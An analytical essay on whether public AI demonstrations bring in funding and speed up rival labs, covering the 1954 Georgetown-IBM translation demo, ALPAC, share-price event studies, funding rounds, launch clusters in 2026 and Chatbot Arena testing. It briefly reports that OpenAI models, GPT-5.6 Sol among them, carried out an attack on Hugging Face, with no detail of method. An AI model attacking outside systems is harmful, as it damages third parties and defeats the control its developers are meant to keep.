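For example, the Russian word *ugla* means "of an angle". The program found the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle" and had a code that made the program check what came next. The ending *-a* had a code that selected "angle", while *-ya* would have selected "coal". The ending *-a* also had its own translation, "of", and another code that put this before the noun, giving "of angle". The program did not represent nouns, verbs or sentence structure.

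The event was a display, in Collins's terms. Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin chose the sentences and built the dictionary around them. Most of the 60 or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes." None were negative or questions. The dictionary contained whole verb forms such as "is determined", so the program never had to work out a verb's ending. People who knew no Russian had already tested the rules by hand, using cards.

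Hutchins doesn't think the demonstration was a fake, since the program really ran. With a larger dictionary, it could have translated other chemistry sentences that fitted the same patterns. But journalists mostly quoted the general sentences, about military courts or a man called Vladimir who comes to work late, and these relied on entries written specially for them.

The *New York Times* put the story on its front page, and dozens of other publications covered it. Hutchins collected the reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* and found that all of them mentioned the 250 words and six rules. Dostert compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flight. But he also predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text in several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence", and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd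 expected a special translating computer within three to five years. Readers therefore learned how small the experiment was, but they also read expert predictions that practical machine translation would follow soon.

### Who paid, and when

Money did follow, but slowly, and another university received some first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | CIA scientists discuss building a translating machine |
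| January 1954 | Georgetown and IBM give their demonstration |
| October 1954 | The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes its first grant for machine translation to MIT: $18,700 |
| 1955 | The Defense Department declines to fund a proposal by Dostert |
| Late 1955 | Soviet researchers run their first translation trials on a computer |
| June 1956 | Georgetown receives its first grant: $100,000, including $65,000 from the CIA |

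The grant figures come from the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*. Hutchins later called CIA funding for Georgetown the "immediate result" of the demonstration, but according to these figures, Georgetown waited almost two and a half years for money. MIT, which had no working system to show, received money 20 months before Georgetown did.

The Defense Department's refusal is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that the demonstration brought in government money. *Machine Translation* (Borel, 1960), a CIA official's statement to Congress, quotes the department's representatives as saying they would be very interested in such a device "once its feasibility has been firmly established". A year earlier, Dostert had told the press that the experiment had established that feasibility.

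The CIA had its own reasons to pay. Borel told Congress that the agency wanted Soviet scientific literature in English quickly, and that its volume was growing faster than the supply of competent translations. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017) cites a 1948 study that found a third of non-English scientific papers were in Russian. The government also paid for human translation, which needed no computer demonstration. In 1955, the American Institute of Physics used an NSF grant to begin publishing an English version of a leading Soviet physics journal.

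Dostert also had unusually good connections. He had worked for the CIA's wartime predecessor and was a friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Officials might have listened to him even without the publicity, but a front-page story must have made it easier for them to justify a grant.

The demonstration may have helped Georgetown indirectly, by prompting Soviet research. Dimitrij Panov, who directed a Soviet scientific institute, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system. His survey of the field that October led the KGB to support research, and by 1956 his colleagues had a prototype that resembled the American one in several respects. Hutchins writes that Soviet interest seemed at the time to have prompted Georgetown's 1956 grant. If so, Georgetown's demonstration alarmed a rival, whose response then brought Georgetown money. This is close to what the racing view describes,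 but the evidence is what people at the time thought had prompted the grant. In his 1960 statement, Borel emphasised the volume of Russian literature and treated the Soviet translation programme as a side issue.

The demonstration may also have raised money for the whole field. Hutchins credits it with stimulating research at several other institutions, and the Air Force sponsored its first project, at Harvard, in the same year. But work at MIT and the University of Washington had begun before 1954 (House Committee on Science and Astronautics, *Research on Mechanical Translation*, 1960). Most researchers disliked Dostert's publicity and thought the demonstration misleading, but they weren't ready to demonstrate anything of their own and may have benefited from his.

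Georgetown eventually received about $1.7 million, less than a tenth of the $19.8 million that the government counted as spending on machine translation. The newly funded team examined the coding behind the 1954 program for a few months, then abandoned it. The sponsors had in effect funded a team and a goal, and they got almost no further use from the system that had made headlines. The demonstration may have brought the money sooner or made Georgetown a more likely recipient, but the government would probably have funded machine translation anyway because of Cold War demand.

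### What ALPAC did with the old sentences

By the mid-1960s the sponsors wanted to know what their funding had produced. The NSF, the CIA and the Defense Department commissioned a review from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in 1964 and published its report in November 1966.

ALPAC (1966) found that readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower, and understood 29 per cent less, than readers of human translations. Editing improved the results, but the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. The report also printed passages from four recent systems, one of which, based largely on Georgetown's later work, translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

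Below these passages the committee put sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks this was unfair, because the later systems had to translate text nobody had prepared for them, while the 1954 system had to handle only sentences its makers had chosen. The committee used a successful demonstration as evidence of failure, which is an example of the promise-requirement cycle, in which people later judge a project by the promise that helped to launch it. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, drew a more useful lesson in a separate statement. Harvey Brooks, the chairman of another Academy committee, quoted it in a letter printed at the front of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). Pierce warned that small experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", and asked for $2.5 million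 to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language.

ALPAC's report probably turned a gradual withdrawal of funding for machine translation in the United States into a lasting one, partly by making the field look disreputable. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found that sponsors had already been losing confidence and reducing funds for four or five years. Georgetown had received nothing since 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, wrote that the report led to the "virtual elimination" of government support, though he considered the cut timely because existing methods had run out of room to improve. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s, although people often say the report killed machine translation in the United States.

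A demonstration can therefore reduce a field's funding as well as increase it, though the loss may come 12 years later and affect people who had no part in the demonstration.

### The perceptron

The US Navy was already funding the perceptron when it demonstrated it in July 1958, which makes the demonstration a useful comparison. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron as a simple network of artificial neurons that learned from examples. For the demonstration, he simulated it on an IBM 704, the successor to Dostert's 701. After about 50 attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

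The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. This publicity could not have brought in Rosenblatt's first grant. At most, the demonstration helped him keep his support and let the Navy show what it was getting for its money. Sormani cites the historian Jonnie Penn, who found that Rosenblatt and the other leading American founders of AI all relied on military funding.

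Researchers seem to think that promises help them raise money. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, many of whom admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to persuade investors and secure funds. They also worried that hype would raise expectations they couldn't meet. Their remarks are good evidence about how researchers raise money, but a researcher who exaggerates and gets a grant can't know whether the exaggeration was necessary.

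### Measuring a demonstration by its share price

Share prices offer a more precise test for companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Economists use a method called an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then calculate how far the shares departed from that pattern on the day of an event. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

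Here *β* measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and *α* is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, often about a year of trading. If a share with a *β* of 1.5 and an *α* of zero falls 5 per cent on a day when the market falls 2 per cent, the expected return is −3 per cent and the abnormal return is −2 per cent.

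In February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. On 8 February, after Reuters reported the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7.7 per cent, reducing its market value by roughly $100 billion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 1.1 per cent that day. Assuming a *β* of 1.1 and an *α* of zero, the market's fall would account for a drop of 1.2 per cent in Alphabet's shares, leaving an abnormal return of about −6.5 per cent, or a loss of around $85 billion.

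The fall in Alphabet's shares may have had causes other than the factual error. Google held an event in Paris on the day of the fall, where it gave investors little information about when the public could use Bard. The day before, Microsoft had shown a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. Alphabet's shares had risen by more than 4 per cent that day, so part of the fall may have been a correction. The abnormal return measures the combined effect. Still, a fall this large suggests that investors saw Bard as evidence of whether Google could defend its search business, which was worth far more than a chatbot.

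The loss also didn't reduce Alphabet's cash, because the company paid for its research mostly out of profits and did not need to sell shares that week. A lower share price can still give a company a reason to hurry, even if its research budget doesn't change, because it makes employees' shares less valuable and puts pressure on executives.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek's R1

The largest market reaction was a fall in the shares of Nvidia, a chip designer, after another company's demonstration. Investors had begun to worry that DeepSeek's R1 showed how to build strong models with fewer chips. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent and it lost roughly $589 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5 per cent that day. If Nvidia's *β* was about 2 and its *α* zero, its expected fall was 3 per cent and its abnormal return about −14 per cent.

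That calculation probably understates the effect. Nvidia made up more than 6 per cent of the index, so its fall accounted for about one percentage point of the index's 1.5 per cent fall. Other chip and data-centre companies fell for the same reason. Subtracting the index's movement therefore removes part of the reaction the study is meant to measure. A researcher could avoid this by comparing Nvidia with shares that had little to do with AI.

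Researchers can get very different results from an event study if they choose its dates after seeing the prices. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, when American markets were closed for a public holiday, and Nvidia's shares rose slightly over the next four trading days. They fell on 27 January, after a weekend in which DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart and commentators argued about what R1 had cost to train. A study of the first four trading days would have found no harm to Nvidia, while a study of 27 January alone would have missed the recovery of almost 9 per cent the next day.

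While some technology shares fell on 27 January, Apple's and Meta's rose, perhaps because cheaper models would help companies that use AI in their own products. So investors changed their minds about who would profit from AI, rather than simply putting more or less money into it. They could not buy shares in DeepSeek, whose founder had already said that money was not its problem.

### Studies of more than one launch

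Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the demonstrations that moved prices. Looking at many companies or many launches reduces this problem. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, estimates how much of the work at listed American companies generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, companies where it could do more of the work earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than companies where it could do less.

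This large difference supports the idea that a public release can change where investors see value. But the companies that gained were mostly potential users of AI, not labs. ChatGPT was also a product anyone could try, so investors could learn much more from it than from a staged demonstration.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined yields on US bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it at the current price, so it indicates how much a government or company must pay to borrow. If a release convinced investors that AI would soon make the economy grow much faster, long-term yields should usually rise, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save.

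Yields on long-term government and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as a sign that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, such as catastrophe or vast abundance, were less likely. Perhaps investors had expected even more from the new models. Lower corporate yields would also make it slightly cheaper for companies to borrow for data centres, which could help labs even if investors were no more enthusiastic about AI.

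It is hard to isolate the effect of model releases on bond prices because there are few major releases and other economic news constantly moves prices. This has since become harder because labs now launch models so close together that their event windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, so a study using a one-week window could not have separated their effects.

### Private funding rounds

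Share prices can't be used to measure how investors respond to demonstrations by a company without traded shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their early money privately. Several large investments came soon after major demonstrations.

| Showing | Investment announced afterwards | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, February 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft, July 2019 | OpenAI was setting up a profit-making arm that could accept investors |
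| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A reported $10 billion from Microsoft, January 2023 | The press had reported advanced talks with Microsoft in October 2022 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, March 2025 | The press had reported talks about $2 billion at $60 billion in January |
| OpenAI's popular image generator, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank, six days later | The press had reported talks with SoftBank in January |

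The table's last column weakens what would otherwise look like strong support for the racing view. In three of the four cases, reporters knew about the funding talks before the demonstration, and in the fourth, OpenAI was already changing its structure so that it could take such money. Labs may schedule launches to suit their fundraising, and a lab with a good new model has reason to raise money while it is ahead. Better models could also lead to both the launch and the investment without either causing the other.

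The Anthropic case allows a slightly better comparison because the press reported terms before the launch. The valuation hardly changed, while the amount raised grew by $1.5 billion. The new model may have attracted the extra money, but rising sales may have done so too, and reports of unfinished talks are not always accurate.

Large investors also don't have to wait for the public demonstration. Bill Gates, who was still advising Microsoft, has described a September 2022 demonstration in which OpenAI's model correctly answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from a school biology exam. That was two months before the public saw ChatGPT and six months before OpenAI released GPT-4. Investors with this kind of access can ask the model their own questions. Public attention might still matter to them, since it suggests that customers will come and that other investors will want shares later.

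A convincing study would compare the terms investors offered a lab just before and just after a demonstration whose date the lab did not choose, such as a scheduled contest. It would need many such cases and access to private negotiations, and labs and investors have little reason to give that access.

### When a claim to investors becomes fraud

When a company uses a demonstration to raise money, American securities law forbids it to mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. This applies to private start-ups selling shares as well as to listed companies. Regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing".

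In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. He had raised more than $42 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases without human help. According to the prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand. If the prosecutors are right, investors paid for an ability that the app did not have.

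Most AI demonstrations are far from this. A lab that films ten attempts and publishes the one success has shown something that really happened, and the law leaves labs plenty of room to choose flattering examples. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission breaks the main rule against misleading investors only if it makes something the company said misleading. A lab that tells investors its model "reliably" completes a task while hiding nine failures is taking a much greater legal risk than one that shows the same clip and makes no claim about how often the model succeeds.

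This link in the racing argument is therefore plausible but weaker than the famous cases suggest. Demonstrations probably matter most to a young company with little revenue and no rich sponsor, because investors have little else to judge it by. For the leading labs, there is good evidence that demonstrations can move market values by tens of billions of dollars in a day, but poor evidence that they increase how much a lab can spend. A lab may still hurry to give a demonstration because its executives believe investors are watching, whether or not the money would have come anyway.

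## Whether rivals speed up after a demonstration

On the racing view, a lab will launch earlier than planned after a rival's demonstration. Good evidence for this would include a record of the lab's plan from before the demonstration, a change of date afterwards, and a reason for the change, either from the lab or in its internal documents. Any launch that follows a rival's can look like a response if the earlier plan is unknown. Even when the date is known to have moved, the cause may have been a technical fault or a late delivery of chips, which is why the reason is needed too. Labs rarely publish their plans, so few cases meet this standard.

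### Google after ChatGPT

The closest example is Google's response to ChatGPT. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had LaMDA, a conversational language model it had announced 18 months earlier. Since August it had let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an experimental app, but it hadn't offered the general public a chatbot. Its AI chief, Jeff Dean, told employees that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because giving people wrong information would hurt its reputation more than a startup's, CNBC reported.

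Google soon became less cautious. In December, SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a New York Times report that the company saw generative AI as a "code red" threat to its search engine, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended dozens of meetings to deal with it. CNBC also quotes an internal memo in which Google asked the LaMDA team to work on a response "as a result of ChatGPT" and to put this ahead of other projects for now.

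On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). The public couldn't try it for another six weeks. In April Google merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, and Pichai said the merger would speed up Google's progress.

The memo is unusually good evidence because Google wrote it for the employees who had to carry it out, not for investors. It is still unclear how much earlier Google released Bard because of ChatGPT. Google had announced no date for a public chatbot before ChatGPT came out, so Bard might otherwise have appeared later in 2023 or much later. Millions of people were also using ChatGPT, some for questions they would otherwise have typed into Google, so Google might have reacted less if OpenAI had demonstrated the same model but kept it private.

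### OpenAI after R1 and Gemini 3

DeepSeek's R1 allows a stricter test, because OpenAI had publicly said when its next model would appear. OpenAI had shown o3 and the smaller o3-mini, which were reasoning models like R1, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out.

On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases" (reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). OpenAI released o3-mini three days later. On their own, the post and the timing suggest that R1 hurried the release.

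But OpenAI had already said in December that o3-mini could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that the model was finished and would follow in "a couple of weeks", according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. It came out exactly two weeks later. The full o3 didn't appear until April. Altman may have brought forward something else, but whether or not any release date changed, he had good reason to promise speed in a week when investors doubted American labs.

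R1 may have had more influence on what OpenAI gave away. Three days after its release, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too. In early February OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports Altman's view that the company needed a new approach to open source after DeepSeek. That August, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Six months is a slow response, and Altman had said in January that a new approach to open source wasn't the company's highest priority.

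American politicians reacted to R1 within days, and on 27 January President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Some policies that people might credit to R1 came before the alarm about it had spread. Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, and two days later he ordered officials to write a plan for keeping America's lead in AI. R1 was available by then, but a project of Stargate's size takes much longer than a few days to arrange. The proposals that clearly followed R1 were about China and would not have made American labs train their next models any sooner. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with the country, and members of the House of Representatives proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices.

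Later in 2025 OpenAI may really have brought a launch forward. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes it as the first in a flurry of releases that included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Altman declared a "code red" of his own, and The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned GPT-5.2 for late December but moved it earlier. It came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, then a senior executive at OpenAI, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. If The Verge was right, OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 by launching a nearly finished model perhaps two weeks early.

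### China after AlphaGo

A demonstration might prompt a whole country to speed up its AI work. In a book, Kai-Fu Lee calls AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie in May 2017 a "Sputnik moment" and credits it with setting off Beijing's rush to match American AI. Lee ran a fund that invested in Chinese AI companies, which could gain from the idea of a national rush.

People closer to China's 2017 AI plan gave some support to a weaker version of this claim. Quartz reported that two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in its ambitions. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the government also blocked live coverage of Ke's match. Officials evidently thought the result mattered to the public, but that doesn't show that it changed their technology policy.

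That policy probably did not originate with AlphaGo. In July 2015, before the program had beaten any professional, China's cabinet included AI among 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" strategy. Government departments issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and the premier mentioned AI in his annual report to parliament in March 2017, two months before Ke lost.

Scholars have also offered explanations of China's 2017 AI plan that don't depend on AlphaGo. *AI Policy and China*, from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, describes two readings of the plan, one that it was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) placed the plan within a worldwide enthusiasm for AI, when Chinese cities were hosting flashy conferences and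 mid-sized firms were eager to show off self-driving cars.

Unlike Ke's defeat, the Seoul match of March 2016 came early enough to have raised AI's priority, and the professors' remarks are consistent with that. So AlphaGo probably strengthened a policy that China already had, which is a much smaller effect than Lee's version implies.

### A crowded week in July

By 2026 labs were launching models so often that almost any release closely followed a rival's. On 8 July that year, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) launched Grok 4.5. The next day, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to everyone and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1.

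The US government influenced at least one of the release dates that make this look like a race. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 on 26 June but restricted it to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Min (2026), in *OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI push new AI models*, quotes OpenAI's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools from users". The daily newsletter mtslive, in *7/9*, says the model had been ready for some time. Last Week in AI (2026) noted that people disputed how much the government had delayed the release. Still, no rival's demonstration could explain why OpenAI announced the model and then held it back for two weeks.

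Grok 4.5 also does not look like an answer to GPT-5.6. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as aimed at two older models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI might still have picked Wednesday to avoid launching on the same day as OpenAI. That would be a response to a rival, but it would have changed the date by only a day or so.

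### How often launches coincide by chance

Even if labs ignored each other completely, some weeks would be crowded. Suppose four labs each release a model eight times a year, on random dates. These rates are invented. The chance that a particular lab releases at least one model in a given week is

*p* = 1 − e<sup>−8/52</sup> ≈ 0.143

The chance that at least three of the four labs do so in the same week is

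4*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.0104

Multiplying by 52 gives about 0.54 such fixed calendar weeks a year, or roughly one every two years. A journalist who can start the seven days on any date will find more clusters, between one and two a year at these rates.

Real release counts make coincidence even more likely. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven labs, including the three that launched in the July week. The last column below applies the same calculation to his totals, assuming all seven labs released equally often.

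| Period | Flagship releases by seven labs | Calendar weeks in which at least three labs would release by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | One in about 18 years |
| 2025 | 24 | One in about two and a half years |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | About two a year |

A week is crowded only when three launches fall in it, so the number of crowded weeks grows much faster than the number of launches. Launches doubled between 2024 and 2025, which made a crowded week about seven times as likely. A cluster that would have been unusual in 2024 was therefore ordinary by 2026.

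The result depends heavily on what counts as a release. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* includes every variant and recorded 32 releases by OpenAI, 18 by Google, 16 by Anthropic and nine by Meta in a 180-day period in 2026. At those rates, at least three of the four labs would release in the same week about 15 times a year. That figure is too high because the calculation treats each variant as a separate event, although labs often launch several together. By contrast, *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts only 11 major OpenAI releases between early 2023 and mid-2026.

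A better test would compare the number of crowded weeks expected by chance with the actual number in a dated list, such as the 223 releases in Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026). If the actual number were far higher, something other than chance would be causing launches to cluster, but not necessarily fear of a rival. Labs depend on the same chip suppliers and attend the same conferences, and in 2026 the American labs also waited for decisions from the same government. Anthropic got permission to restore Claude Fable 5 on 30 June, little more than a week before GPT-5.6's public release.

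### The response to Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, and by the next day visitors could see it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that K3 performed competitively with Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, at a fraction of the cost. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, K3 narrowed the gap but generally didn't match either American model.

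Within weeks, American labs were offering more for less money. Google introduced two cheaper Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost the same as the weaker model it replaced and half as much as Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, by 80 per cent and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked the cheaper offers to customers switching to Chinese models.

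However, OpenAI was already considering price cuts before the Chinese demonstration. On 11 June, five weeks before K3 appeared, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. OpenAI had not yet decided, so K3 may have prompted the final decision or made the cuts deeper.

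K3 also drew American companies into a policy debate. On 24 July, three days before Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, 235 companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Willison thought the letter was meant to head off any push to restrict such models. Microsoft led the effort, Nvidia and Amazon signed, and OpenAI added its name later. Signing a letter or cutting prices doesn't show that a company has sped up its research.

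### The quiet month that followed

The leading AI labs seemed to go quiet in August, only weeks after K3 had given American labs a reason to hurry. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its unreleased model, had "critical" cyber abilities, the most serious level in its safety rules. It promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

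OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as were many other experiments that did not yet meet its new security rules. Monitoring the models now added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. OpenAI gave its models' attack on Hugging Face and the test results for Astra as its reasons.

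Claims about racing usually lack evidence like this, in which a lab had a plan, changed it and gave its reasons. But OpenAI slowed down, and its reasons had nothing to do with a rival's demonstration. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look responsible. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety organisation Fathom, suggests another possible motive. He thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Siegler mentions less flattering explanations for the lull, including that labs had run out of computing power or wanted to control their spending before going public.

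Anthropic did not follow. In a 186-page report published on 14 August, it argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Smaller launches continued at other labs. Google released a new Gemini Flash model in mid-August, and Meta released the low-cost Muse Spark 1.2.

The lull ended with another cluster in the first days of September, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released models within three days (Learn Prompting, *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited who could use its advanced cyber features, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, attributes to fear of hacking. Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* describes the days before Astra's launch as a familiar window in which other labs try to capture attention. If so, the other labs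 were responding to a demonstration that hadn't happened yet. This is a commentator's interpretation, and the launch dates fit it but could also be a coincidence.

### Faster launches and faster research

A lab can launch sooner without speeding up its research. Suppose it finishes a model every four months and normally waits two months before releasing it. If a rival's demonstration leads it to release models as soon as they are finished, the next launch comes two months early, but later launches are again four months apart because the lab still finishes models at the same rate. To keep launching more often, it would have to speed up its research or divide the same progress into smaller updates.

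Labs seem to split their progress across more releases. Google's early September launch was its third Flash model in six weeks, which hardly amounts to three generations of research. So although Segreto's count shows flagship models coming out about four times as often in early 2026 as in 2024, it does not show that research moved about four times as fast.

Research may still have sped up for reasons unrelated to demonstrations. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that if AI were helping to improve itself, the labs where this was happening should release products more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. *Plotting AI model release cadence* checked his claim against the releases of five labs and found that two were accelerating and three were not. If rivals' demonstrations were the main cause, we might expect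 all five to accelerate, since they all saw the same demonstrations. But a lab short of money or chips may be unable to respond even if it wants to.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that the Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful OpenAI model that the public could not use. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, the day Moonshot unveiled K3, so OpenAI had built the more powerful model before it could react to K3.

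ChatGPT is the best candidate for a demonstration that changed a rival's research as well as its launch dates. Google quickly released Bard, which was based on existing work. Gemini, a new family of models developed after Google merged its research groups, took until December 2023, a year after ChatGPT. Alarm over ChatGPT may have led Google to build Gemini sooner, but Google also told the LaMDA team to put other projects second, so some of the speed it gained on chatbots came from delaying other work.

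## Whether showcases decide which benchmarks and problems labs choose

The racing view predicts showcase-driven development, in which labs choose research goals, tests or launch dates based on how well the results will show in public, and neglect equally useful work that is hard to show. This prediction is difficult to test because the features that make a task good publicity often make it good for research too.

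### How a test becomes a target

Labs can measure their models in thousands of ways, but they compete on only a few tests. Such a test usually has to be hard, easy to score, easy to explain and not yet passed by another lab. If models already score 95 per cent, a one-point gain impresses few people and may be smaller than the error rate in the answer key. If experts disagree about how to mark an answer, a rival can dispute the result. Journalists will ignore a test that takes an hour to explain, and the second lab to pass a test gets much less attention than the first.

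Few tasks meet all these conditions. Writing a good legal argument is a hard task that is easy to explain, but lawyers disagree about which of two arguments is better. Software can check a formal proof in advanced mathematics, but most people couldn't say what the theorem is about.

The unit distance problem is a rare exception. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he guessed roughly how fast that maximum grows as points are added. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to his guess. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. A lab looking for publicity would choose it, but so might a lab testing whether its model could do original mathematics.

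### High-definition television in 1981

A public demonstration can influence what a whole industry tries to achieve. In February 1981, the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed its high-definition television system at an engineering conference in San Francisco. The picture was wider than on an American set and had 1,125 lines instead of 525. The signal needed several times the bandwidth of an American broadcast channel, so no ordinary station could have transmitted it. But NHK ran the system on a closed circuit, and the audience could admire the picture without thinking about that limit.

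The demonstration gave NHK's system a head start as a possible standard. The American network CBS began giving demonstrations with NHK, and in 1986 the United States supported the Japanese system as a world standard. European governments and manufacturers blocked it and paid for a rival system of their own.

American broadcasters then arranged a demonstration of the same pictures in Washington in January 1987, because they wanted to stop the government from giving unused television channels to two-way radio, according to Joel Brinkley's history *Defining Vision*. Later that year the Federal Communications Commission set up an advisory committee, which had laboratories test competing systems for interference and reception as well as picture quality. The committee dropped NHK's analogue entry in 1993, and the United States adopted a digital standard in 1996.

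The early demonstrations persuaded Americans that the next television should have a sharper, wider picture, but an outside body chose who would supply it, after testing what the demonstrations had left out. AI developers have often had more control over their tests.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

For several years the best-known public ranking of chatbots was Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. The ranking made an excellent target for labs because anyone could understand it and a lab could always try to take first place.

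In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points. They also submitted two copies of the same model, which finished 17 points apart with four other models between them.

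Luck can produce part of this gain. If random error in a rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies of a model will on average score about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning only 53 per cent of votes, but it can move a model up several places when ratings are close together.

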